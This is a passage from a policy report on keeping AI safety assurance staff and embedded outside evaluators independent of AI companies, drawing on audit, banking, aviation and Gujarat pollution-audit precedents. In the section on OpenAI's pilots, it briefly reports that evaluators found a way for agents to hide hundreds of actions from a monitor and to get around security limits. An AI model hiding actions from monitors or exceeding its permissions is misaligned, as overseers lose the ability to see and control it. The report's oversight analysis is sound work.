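Auditors can also grow too close to a client without owning shares in it, so senior partners must hand over the audit after a set number of years. Their replacements have less reason to defend old judgements. The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit's quality may serve for up to five consecutive years, and must then stay out of both roles for five years. Other senior partners on the audit may serve for up to seven years and must then leave it for two.

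The cooling-off rule is meant to keep auditors from going easy on a client's finance chief who could soon hire them. If a member of the audit team takes a job with influence over the client's accounts, the audit firm normally loses its independence unless she left the team at least a year before the current audit began.

An auditor who joins a client would also know how her old colleagues plan their checks. *ET Section 101*, a standard of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, applies when former partners or staff take a key position at a client within a year of leaving the firm. If they deal closely with the audit team, someone must review the next audit to see whether the team was sceptical enough of its former colleague. The largest firms must also require staff to report job talks with a client, and must then take them off that client's audit at once and review the work they did on it.

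The rules also cover client employees who join the audit firm. They may not take part in auditing any period when they worked for the client. Similarly, internal auditors may not assess anything they recently ran.

#### What the ban leaves in place

The SEC forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, and an audit partner may not earn a bonus for selling the client other services. But the client still pays the audit firm and can take its business elsewhere, so a firm that wants to keep a large client has a reason to be agreeable. Arthur Andersen's auditors were barred from owning WorldCom shares when they found no problem with its accounts.

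Compliance is another weakness. The SEC relaxed some of its independence rules in 2020, including those on loans, but kept the share ban. *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022), published by the Texas accountants' society TXCPA, criticises the changes for ignoring whether audit firms obey the existing rules well enough.

### Bonuses for bank control staff

In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, adopted pay principles. One is that banks should pay risk and control staff independently of the business areas they oversee, and well enough to reflect the importance of the job. The European Banking Authority's guidelines add that these staff should receive mostly fixed pay, and that any bonus should depend mainly on how well they do their control work.

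If a risk officer's bonus were 0.1% of a trading desk's profit, blocking a trade that the desk expected to earn $20 million would cost her $20,000. Under the bank rules, her bonus could instead depend on whether she checked the desk's limits on time, so blocking the trade would not directly reduce it.

The bank rule works because a bank has many businesses, so a risk officer who checks one of them can earn a bonus that depends little on it. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from a few models, which their safety staff check. A bonus based on company profit would depend on the products these staff judge, and so would the value of their shares. The rule would fit Alphabet better, because it earns so much from advertising that a delay to one of Google DeepMind's models would matter less.

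### How common performance pay is in internal audit

The IIA has no ban on owning shares like the SEC's. *Incentives for dishonesty* (Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues, 2017) quotes the IIA's 2016 standard that internal auditors must "avoid any conflict of interest". That wording doesn't settle whether a bonus is such a conflict.

In practice many companies accept the risk. FM magazine's *Internal auditors' job satisfaction higher with incentive pay, survey finds* (2014) reports on a survey of 1,600 North American internal auditors, in which about half of chief audit executives and 39% of audit staff received bonuses based on profit or revenue. Those who did were more satisfied with their jobs and more loyal to their employers. Their answers showed no loss of objectivity, but such answers would not reveal a shift in judgement that the auditors themselves hadn't noticed.

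Balafoutas and colleagues cite another survey, of 450 internal auditors in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. More than half had some variable pay, which depended on the company's success in 43% of cases and on the results of the audited unit in 8%. Bank regulators try to prevent bonuses tied to the audited unit's results. These surveys covered bonuses and variable pay, so they don't show how many internal auditors own their employer's shares.

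Promotion can have the same effect as a bonus. Some companies use internal audit as a training ground for managers, and 31% of the auditors in Balafoutas and colleagues' sample worked under such a scheme. These auditors may later need a job from someone they have audited. A safety researcher who hopes to join the team that builds the next model is in a similar position.

### Evidence on pay and judgement

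#### Experiments and surveys with internal auditors

Balafoutas and colleagues also ran an experiment with 95 internal auditors at two conferences in Germany. Each participant had three minutes to find the 10 wrong answers in a list of 30 sums, and then used an answer key to score someone else's sheet. For 50 of the participants, these scores determined how much money people received.

Participants reported their partner's score accurately on average when it affected only the partner's pay. They overstated it by 16% when the pair shared their combined earnings equally, and understated it by 22% when the two competed for a higher payment.

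Sharing earnings resembles owning equity, because a good report on a colleague's work makes both people richer. Each extra point reported earned the participant only €1, yet eleven people gave their partner a perfect score when only two partners had earned one. Still, 35 of the 50 auditors reported truthfully while sharing earnings, and 29 did so in all three rounds. However, the stakes were small, and nobody risked a job or a reputation.

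The sums had correct answers, so most people who overstated a score probably knew they were doing it. Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman argued in 2006 that biased audits are usually not deliberate. An auditor who would benefit from a favourable answer accepts weaker evidence for it, and each small concession makes the next one easier. They based this on earlier research in psychology and the history of audit regulation, not on a new experiment.

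If they are right, a safety researcher could be honest and still dismiss four dangerous answers out of 200 as noise. Telling her to be objective or making her disclose her shares would not help much, because she would not feel biased.

Another study found that a sizeable proportion of internal auditors were reluctant to extend an audit when they should, but those with incentive pay or shares were no more reluctant than the rest. Further work might turn up something that hurt the company's earnings and the auditors' own bonuses or shares. To get candid answers, the study used a randomised response technique, in which chance helps determine what each person answers. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission, but researchers can still estimate how many people would admit to being reluctant.

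This result suggests that auditors hold back for reasons other than pay, such as a difficult boss or a tight deadline. If so, taking away a safety researcher's equity would do less for her independence than protecting her job. But the technique adds random noise to the answers, so it could miss a modest effect of pay.

However, Balafoutas and colleagues cite Schneider (2003) for the argument that rewards influence internal auditors much as they influence managers. They also cite Omar and Stewart (2015), who found that pay based on company performance biased auditors' decisions but found no such effect for pay based on individual performance. This suggests that a safety researcher at an AI company could earn a bonus for her own good work without much harm to her judgement.

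#### A study of British companies

*CAE Remuneration and Financial Reporting Quality* (2021) combines a survey of chief audit executives at 219 companies listed in Britain with the companies' accounts, so it examines results rather than judgements made in a test. At 146 of the companies, the chief audit executive's pay depended partly on company performance, and the other 73 paid a fixed salary. The study concludes that companies paying a fixed salary tend to have more objective auditors and more reliable accounts.

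The evidence that fixed pay makes accounts more reliable is weak. The study measures reliability by how well a company's accounting entries match its cash flows, and a lower number is better. The average was almost the same at companies with fixed pay (0.077) as at the others (0.078). Yet the statistical model estimates that fixed pay lowers the number by almost 1, although no company in the sample had a number above 0.309. Unless the model used a different scale, that estimate can't be right.

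The evidence on objectivity is a little stronger. Heads of audit with fixed pay rated their own objectivity at 3.70 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 for those with performance pay. But these are self-ratings, and companies with fixed pay also had more independent audit committees, which could explain part of the gap. The study also found that accounts tended to be better where the audit committee approved the head of audit's pay, and worse where the chief executive did. That fits the case for a functional reporting line, but it comes from the same doubtful model.

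#### How outsiders react

People who rely on internal auditors' work seem to discount it when the auditors have incentive pay. DeZoort, Houston and Peters (2001), in *The Impact of Internal Auditor Compensation and Role on External Auditors' Planning*, gave 76 external auditors from four large firms a description of a company's internal audit team. They varied whether the team earned a fixed salary or could earn incentive pay, whether it mainly audited or mainly gave advice, and whether the task was an objective test of controls or a subjective valuation of inventory.

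Incentive pay made the external auditors rely less on the internal team and plan more hours of their own work for the subjective valuation, but made no difference to the objective test. When the team mainly gave advice, the external auditors considered it less objective but relied on it just as much.

*Does Incentive-Based Compensation for Chief Internal Auditors Impact Objectivity?* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2017) found that companies paid higher fees to their external auditors when internal auditors' pay depended on company performance. The association was stronger for shares and options than for cash bonuses. External auditors probably trusted the internal team less and did more of the work themselves, although companies that pay in shares may also be harder to audit.

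Neither study shows that the internal auditors were biased. Even so, a safety team is much less useful if readers discount its opinion, and judging whether a filter is good enough for release is more like a valuation than a test of controls. The case for removing equity is therefore strongest for the staff who make that judgment. Staff who only count how often the filter fails could keep their shares, as long as others can repeat the count.

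#### Options and silence

*How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, a working paper, finds that people with unvested stock options are most willing to report wrongdoing when the exercise price is above the share price. Their options are not yet worth anything, so they have little to lose. Anthropic's staff are in the opposite position because their options are already worth a lot.

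Companies may use options to keep staff quiet. In a study of 663 companies in shareholder lawsuits, those that misreported their results granted ordinary employees options equal to 2.49% of their shares during the misconduct, compared with 1.62% at similar companies. The extra options could have kept employees from speaking up, or fast-growing companies could be more likely both to grant options and to exaggerate their results.

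#### When options helped

One experiment found that equity made overseers stricter. Accounting Today's *Audit Committee Comp Influences Auditor Support* describes a study led by Jim Bierstaker of Villanova University. The researchers gave 56 audit committee members an invented dispute between managers and the external auditor. Members who imagined that their pay included long-term options were more likely to side with the auditor.

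A director with long-term options has a reason to want bad accounts corrected now, because the share price may fall when the truth comes out. This is a reason not to ban all equity for overseers, and to favour long vesting periods for those who have it. But this reasoning may not apply to a safety committee, because a dangerous model might mainly hurt people other than shareholders.

### Pay options for AI safety staff

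An AI company can combine parts of all three regimes. The table shows how six options would change what a safety researcher could lose by giving a warning, through a fall in the share price or through dismissal.

| Option | Stake in the share price | Loss if dismissed | Main cost | Whom it may drive away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in place of equity | None | Remains if the cash vests over time | The company spends cash; she misses any growth | People who expect the company to grow fast |
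| Awards of fixed value | None until she gets the shares, and none after if she sells at once | Remains | The company issues more shares when the price is low | The same people |
| Vesting that continues after dismissal | Remains | None | The company pays people who no longer work there | Hardly anyone |
| Sale on appointment | None from shares she already owns | Remains | Tax and missed growth | Long-serving staff with large holdings |
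| Pay set by the board committee | Remains if part of it is equity | Remains, but managers can't punish her through her pay | Directors' time | People who want to be rewarded for helping with launches |
| Recusal | Remains, but no longer affects the decision | Remains | The company loses her expertise on that decision | Hardly anyone |

#### Cash and awards of fixed value

Paying researchers in cash puts them closest to the position of an external auditor, but they can lose out financially. A grant of Anthropic shares worth $3 million in April 2026, when shareholders sold at $25.91 a share, was worth about $9.6 million at the listing price. A researcher who had taken cash instead would have missed the $6.6 million gain that an engineer with the same grant received. A company could offer more cash to make up for this, but it would have to guess its future growth.

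Cash would also attract more applicants who doubt that the company will succeed, and they may be readier to object to a launch. Some might object too readily, which government auditors would count as a bias threat of its own.

An award of fixed value suits a company that is short of cash. The company might, for example, promise an employee $750,000 worth of shares a year for four years, rather than a set number of shares. If the share price halves, she gets twice as many. She has no stake in the price before each payment, and she can avoid having one afterwards by selling the shares at once. If a lock-up would prevent her from selling, the company should pay her in cash instead.

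#### Sale on appointment

An employee who joins the assurance team from another part of the company may already own a lot of shares. Under a rule like the one for new audit clients, she would sell them before starting work. The company could buy her vested shares and replace the unvested ones with cash of the same value on the same schedule. The board committee should approve the price, since managers might otherwise overpay a friendly candidate.

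The people with the most shares to sell are often those who know the models best, and some would refuse the job rather than sell. The company could make selling easier by letting them put the proceeds into a diversified fund, which auditors may also own. They would still miss out on the growth of a company they helped build.

#### Vesting after dismissal

NC State's *Protections, Not Money, Can Boost Internal Corporate Whistleblowing* describes a study comparing money with protection from retaliation as ways to encourage staff to report fraud. Participants who had been offered a reward became more likely to report when the researchers raised it, but those who had not been offered one did not. Taylor, one of the researchers, thinks a reward turns reporting into an economic decision, so people may stay silent if the amount seems too small. She advises companies to focus on protections that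 employees trust.

Continued vesting is a protection of this kind, because it limits what a researcher can lose without paying her to raise an alarm. It works better with cash than with shares. Shares that keep vesting after a dismissal give the researcher a new reason to keep quiet, because she would lose money if she went public with a warning and the share price fell.

#### Pay set by the committee

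A committee that sets the assurance team's pay can also decide what the team's bonuses reward. It should not reward staff for approving launches. Participants in Balafoutas and colleagues' experiment understated other people's work when they gained from a low score, which suggests that rewarding staff for blocking launches would also be a mistake. It would be better to reward the team for finishing its tests on time and for getting results that an outside reviewer reproduces.

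Managers could propose each person's pay, and the directors on the committee could approve it after comparing it with the pay of engineers of similar rank. Reviewing pay for 20 people might take the directors an afternoon a year.

#### Recusal

US government employees with a financial interest in a matter must usually stay out of it. The SEC (2012) reminds its staff that the rule also covers the interests of a spouse or minor child, and of any organisation they are negotiating a job with.

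The recusal rule suits an agency that oversees thousands of companies, because a colleague without shares in the company can take over the case. At an AI company, nearly every colleague owns the same shares. Anthropic's safety and risk committee would also struggle if both of its named members had to recuse themselves. Recusal is more useful for narrower conflicts, such as when a researcher is seeking a job on the team whose model she is judging.

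#### Choosing a combination

The strictest rules make most sense for a small assurance team and the directors who receive its findings. Team members could sell their shares on appointment and receive cash, in an amount the committee approves, that keeps vesting even if the company dismisses them. Other safety staff could keep their equity but would need protection from losing it if they report a danger. The null result on shares is a reason not to expect too much from a ban on holding them, though a ban would still help outsiders trust the team.

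The assurance team would also need a cooling-off rule for transfers. Its members could wait a year, or about three major releases, before joining a group whose models they had assessed. Young researchers who see assurance as a step towards building models might dislike the wait, so the company could let them move immediately to a group whose work they had never assessed.

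## People who work inside a company for an outside body

Cash pay and cooling-off periods would loosen an assurance team's ties to the company, but the company would still employ the team. Two other arrangements involve an outside body. In American aviation, manufacturers employ engineers who check safety on behalf of the government. The regulator receives the findings but does not pay the engineers. In AI, outside organisations have begun to employ and pay evaluators who work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, though these organisations depend on the companies for access.

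### Boeing engineers who act for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new aircraft design in the United States, but it lacks the staff to check every part. Dan Elwell, then its acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that doing all of this work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. US law therefore lets the FAA delegate some of this work to manufacturers' employees. A Boeing engineer can examine the test results for a part and sign a statement on the FAA's behalf that the part meets the safety rules.

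Until 2009 the FAA individually appointed the Boeing engineers who worked on its behalf. It then gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the company runs a unit of these engineers. By 2019 the unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw it.

| | Before 2009 | 2009 to 2021 | Since the 2020 reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the engineers | FAA | Boeing | Boeing, but the FAA must approve new members |
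| Who pays them | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing |
| Who supervises their work for the FAA | FAA staff | Boeing managers, with the FAA overseeing the unit | Boeing managers, but members may talk directly to FAA staff |

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings led flight-control software to push their noses down. The House transportation committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) partly blamed the delegation system. One delegated employee knew that a cockpit alert did not work on aircraft Boeing was delivering, but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the delegated employees who answered perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

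However, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and should continue. The crashes don't show that government employees would have caught the fault, since manufacturers' engineers know the aircraft best and FAA staff also approved parts of the MAX design. The survey is better evidence of a problem with independence, because the delegated employees themselves answered it.

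#### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law gives the FAA a say over who joins the unit, protects communication between unit members and the agency, and makes supervisors liable to fines if they interfere with a member's work. Interference includes threats, harassment, and assigning a member duties that conflict with her work for the FAA. The law also bars FAA employees from earning bonuses for meeting certification deadlines.

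The same law set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. By then Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit, and the panel found that this reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. The panel also met employees who doubted they could report a safety problem without reprisals and found Boeing's several reporting systems confusing.

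A later case suggests that the pressure continued. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, less than half an hour of its 2024 revenue, for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a unit member had decided that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, and that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed the member to sign it off anyway so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

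The member apparently did not give in, and the FAA learned of the incident, so the arrangement may have worked as intended. The FAA has also continued to delegate. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorization for three years, and that September it let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. FAA inspectors and Boeing's unit issue them in alternate weeks.

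A regulator's delegates do not necessarily keep a company's directors informed. Boeing shareholders sued the directors after the crashes, and in 2021 a Delaware court let the main claim proceed. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to the company.

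An AI company could not copy this system by itself, because no US agency has to approve a model before release. If an agency's approval were required, the researcher in the opening case could refuse to sign, and the launch would have to wait. That would give her much more power than any adviser to a board committee has. But the executive could still rank her near the bottom when choosing whom to lay off, so she would need the protections on pay and dismissal just as much.

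### The pledges of September 2026

Embedded evaluators have a different employer, so an executive at the AI company cannot cut their salaries. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting embedded access. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access".

Until then, outsiders had mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Outsiders can't check those procedures if they have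 only the finished model.

Both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI's principles for assessors, published ten days after the pledge, included time to fix problems before publication, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

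### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

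The other evaluators get less. Reuters describes three tiers of access:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
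- In the top tier, where METR is, they also have access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The equity condition resembles the rule that external auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit. Operational independence is harder to achieve, because an evaluator who works in Anthropic's office and on its computers depends on the company for almost everything her work requires, even though it does not pay her salary.

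The team's small size is another limit. Some security professionals quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* welcomed the agreement, but Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thinks six people cannot audit such a company. He argues that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would miss whatever they had no time to read. He also objects to Anthropic's comparison with the examiners whom regulators station at large banks, because those examiners work in larger teams and follow established procedures. The comparison also fails because a bank cannot choose or remove its examiners.

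### OpenAI's pilots and agreements

OpenAI had tried a small version of this before its pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but were escorted and used devices that never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security limits and act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

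OpenAI received the full 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own authority.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises for the Hugging Face investigation that summer, or at most 18 working days between them. They first had only two days, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. But they could be more open about redactions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states at the start that OpenAI made no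 redactions important to the conclusions, apart from those noted in the text.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed of these, in which six people will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a research lab, will check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and correct training.

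The table compares the main terms, as Reuters, Mother Jones, Apollo and thezvi describe them.

| Agreement | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Two people, three weeks | Code, documents, some technical staff | Broad summary, subject to redactions the evaluators could not disclose |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, no reported end date | Close to that of risk assessment staff | No veto over findings; METR may question redactions |
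| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Agreed models, training data, test results and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Length not reported | Records and saved versions of the model from one training run | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, perhaps eight more in 2027 | Approved models, tests, documents and researchers | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
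| Goodfire at OpenAI | Length not reported | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Coverage of the agreements mentions no fees. METR has said that it takes no funding from AI companies, although it uses free computing credits. Goodfire, by contrast, is a business whose findings mainly serve OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks its project looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Apollo offers a monitoring product, which could create a conflict of interest if Apollo sold it to a company it was assessing.

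The reported terms don't specify who can end an agreement early. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has potentially useful rules for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling off between jobs. People in these roles may change employers. METR has since hired Greenblatt, for example, and an evaluator who hoped to join OpenAI next would have a reason to be lenient with it. But rules for disputes offer limited protection if the company can decline to renew a four-month agreement.

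The reported terms don't provide for sending the evaluators' findings directly to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors and trustees can read whatever the evaluators publish, but publication may come after the launch, and redactions may remove the evidence they need. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, which provides for external auditors to report to a board committee. If so, OpenAI could meet the reporting provision by sending the SSC every report, unredacted, on the day the evaluators finish it.

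### Did OpenAI keep its pledge?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups really seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers and a former contact for METR. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to walk back quietly.

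Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an evaluator's team. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. He still thinks the projects are worthwhile and the evaluators well chosen.

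OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. A spokesperson told NPR that evaluators may ask to speak to staff the company has not approved in advance. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's recent leak inquiry also gave it a reason for caution.

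The critics are right about the wording, because someone who may speak only to approved colleagues about agreed subjects, for four months, does not have access like an employee's. The access is still useful because Apollo can examine training data and saved versions of unreleased models, which outside testers rarely see, and can explain in public what it could not assess. But the restrictions make the agreements a poor substitute for a reporting line.

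The finding in the opening case shows why. It concerns a filter that should keep users from getting dangerous help, while OpenAI's first agreements concentrate on how models behave during training and internal use. The researcher would probably find that no evaluator in the building had the job of looking at it. (At Anthropic, she might have better luck if the danger were biological, because SecureBio reviews that part of the risk report.)

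If her finding did fall within Apollo's scope and she mentioned it to an Apollo evaluator in the canteen, the evaluator would have to involve OpenAI before discussing it properly, unless OpenAI had approved her as a contact. Apollo could not publish what she said unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. That disclosure would protect readers of the final report, but it would be unlikely to help the directors within two weeks.

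The day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR proposed that AI developers go further and allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would help the researcher most, because she could explain her finding without her manager learning that she had raised it.

### Auditors whose clients choose and pay them

OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own evaluators, as most companies choose their accountants. The best evidence on how this affects auditors' honesty comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect the plant to hire someone else the next year.

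Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test another system. They randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of money from the plant.
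- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). Independent technicians who measured the same kind of emissions found 59% of plants over the limit. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that some auditors invented their numbers.

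Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The same auditors reported more honestly under the new rules than they did for plants that had hired them, so the difference was not simply due to more honest people doing the audits. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall that came mostly from the worst polluters. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its audits.

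Unlike the bank studies, this experiment can show cause and effect, but the researchers tested the measures together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditors' reason to please the plant, and the repeated measurements made a false report riskier. An AI company that copied only the central fund might get much less improvement.

A second technician can measure a chimney's emissions again, but directors have no agreed measure of a model's safeguards. The plants also faced a regulator that could order the worst polluters to close. More honest reports about an AI model would reduce harm only if the directors, the public or the state acted on them.

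### Dependence on access

An evaluator who takes no fee from the company does not have the Gujarat auditors' main problem. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it is also less likely than most evaluators to need a company's money. But it still needs the developer's permission to study an unreleased model, however much donors give.

When METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Readers could learn that OpenAI had this power, but not what METR would have published without it.

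METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment covering several companies, states that METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them. For a director at the weakest company, a comparison of safety practices would be the most important thing to read. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what future assessors and the public get to see. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledges in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently, and that it avoided some unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships.

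Even a government body can depend on developers for access. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for the state and does not rely on developers' fees. Yet according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), it could not properly verify the final safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's claim that it had fixed an earlier weakness.

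A company's power to grant or refuse access gives it some influence over an evaluator, but not control. METR and Redwood published the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, though only in summary, and METR's report on Hugging Face badly embarrassed OpenAI. OpenAI still signed another agreement with METR in November. A company that has publicly promised outside evaluation would also harm itself by dropping the best-known evaluator, particularly while California's attorney general is suing it.

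The remaining worry is that an evaluator may soften its criticism to keep a relationship with a company, which would leave no trace. Fees make this worse, but the threat of losing access can have the same effect without them. An organisation that exists to study the most advanced models would be seriously harmed if it lost access to one of the two or three companies that build them, whereas OpenAI has three other evaluators.

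Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff can also come to share their point of view. David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision of banks in 2009 and found that its staff were often too deferential to the banks. One person he interviewed said that examiners stationed at a bank began to see things its way within three weeks, which is how long METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI lasted. Bank examiners have a public salary and a legal right of entry, so they were not deferring to protect their fees or access. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, although AI companies already worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals.

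### What the Gujarat rules would look like at an AI company

Random assignment would be difficult at first because few organisations can do this work. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), MINT Research's survey of the field, describes one attempt to develop this capacity by AVERI, an organisation that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. AVERI has proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits. Such levels could help a central body decide which teams qualify for which jobs. The body could then choose at random among the qualified teams, so that a company that needed a biologist would not be assigned a specialist in model internals.

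The money would be easy to find. If a six-person team cost $6 million a year, placing one at each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would cost $36 million a year. Anthropic alone took in that much every five hours in the third quarter of 2026. The companies could pay into a common fund, but someone else would have to run it, or the six would still be choosing their auditors together.

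For repeated checks, a second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests. This would work well for the researcher's 200 dangerous requests, but less well for judging whether a model is trying to deceive its developers, since two honest teams might disagree about that. The second team could still check whether the first had ignored evidence in the logs.

Other safeguards would not help if the company could still withdraw an evaluator's access at will. An access agreement should last at least a year, and management should not be able to end it early without the board committee's consent. If the company suspended an evaluator over a suspected leak, it could let her organisation send a replacement the same day so that the work would continue.

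The evaluators also need to report to someone who can act on their findings. Their contract could require them to send any serious finding, with the evidence intact, to the committee's chair and to management at the same time. A public version could follow once the company has fixed the problem. The company would give up very little secrecy, because directors are already entitled to see its confidential information. In the opening case, the chair would have the researcher's result, the executive's reply and the opinion of someone neither of them employs.
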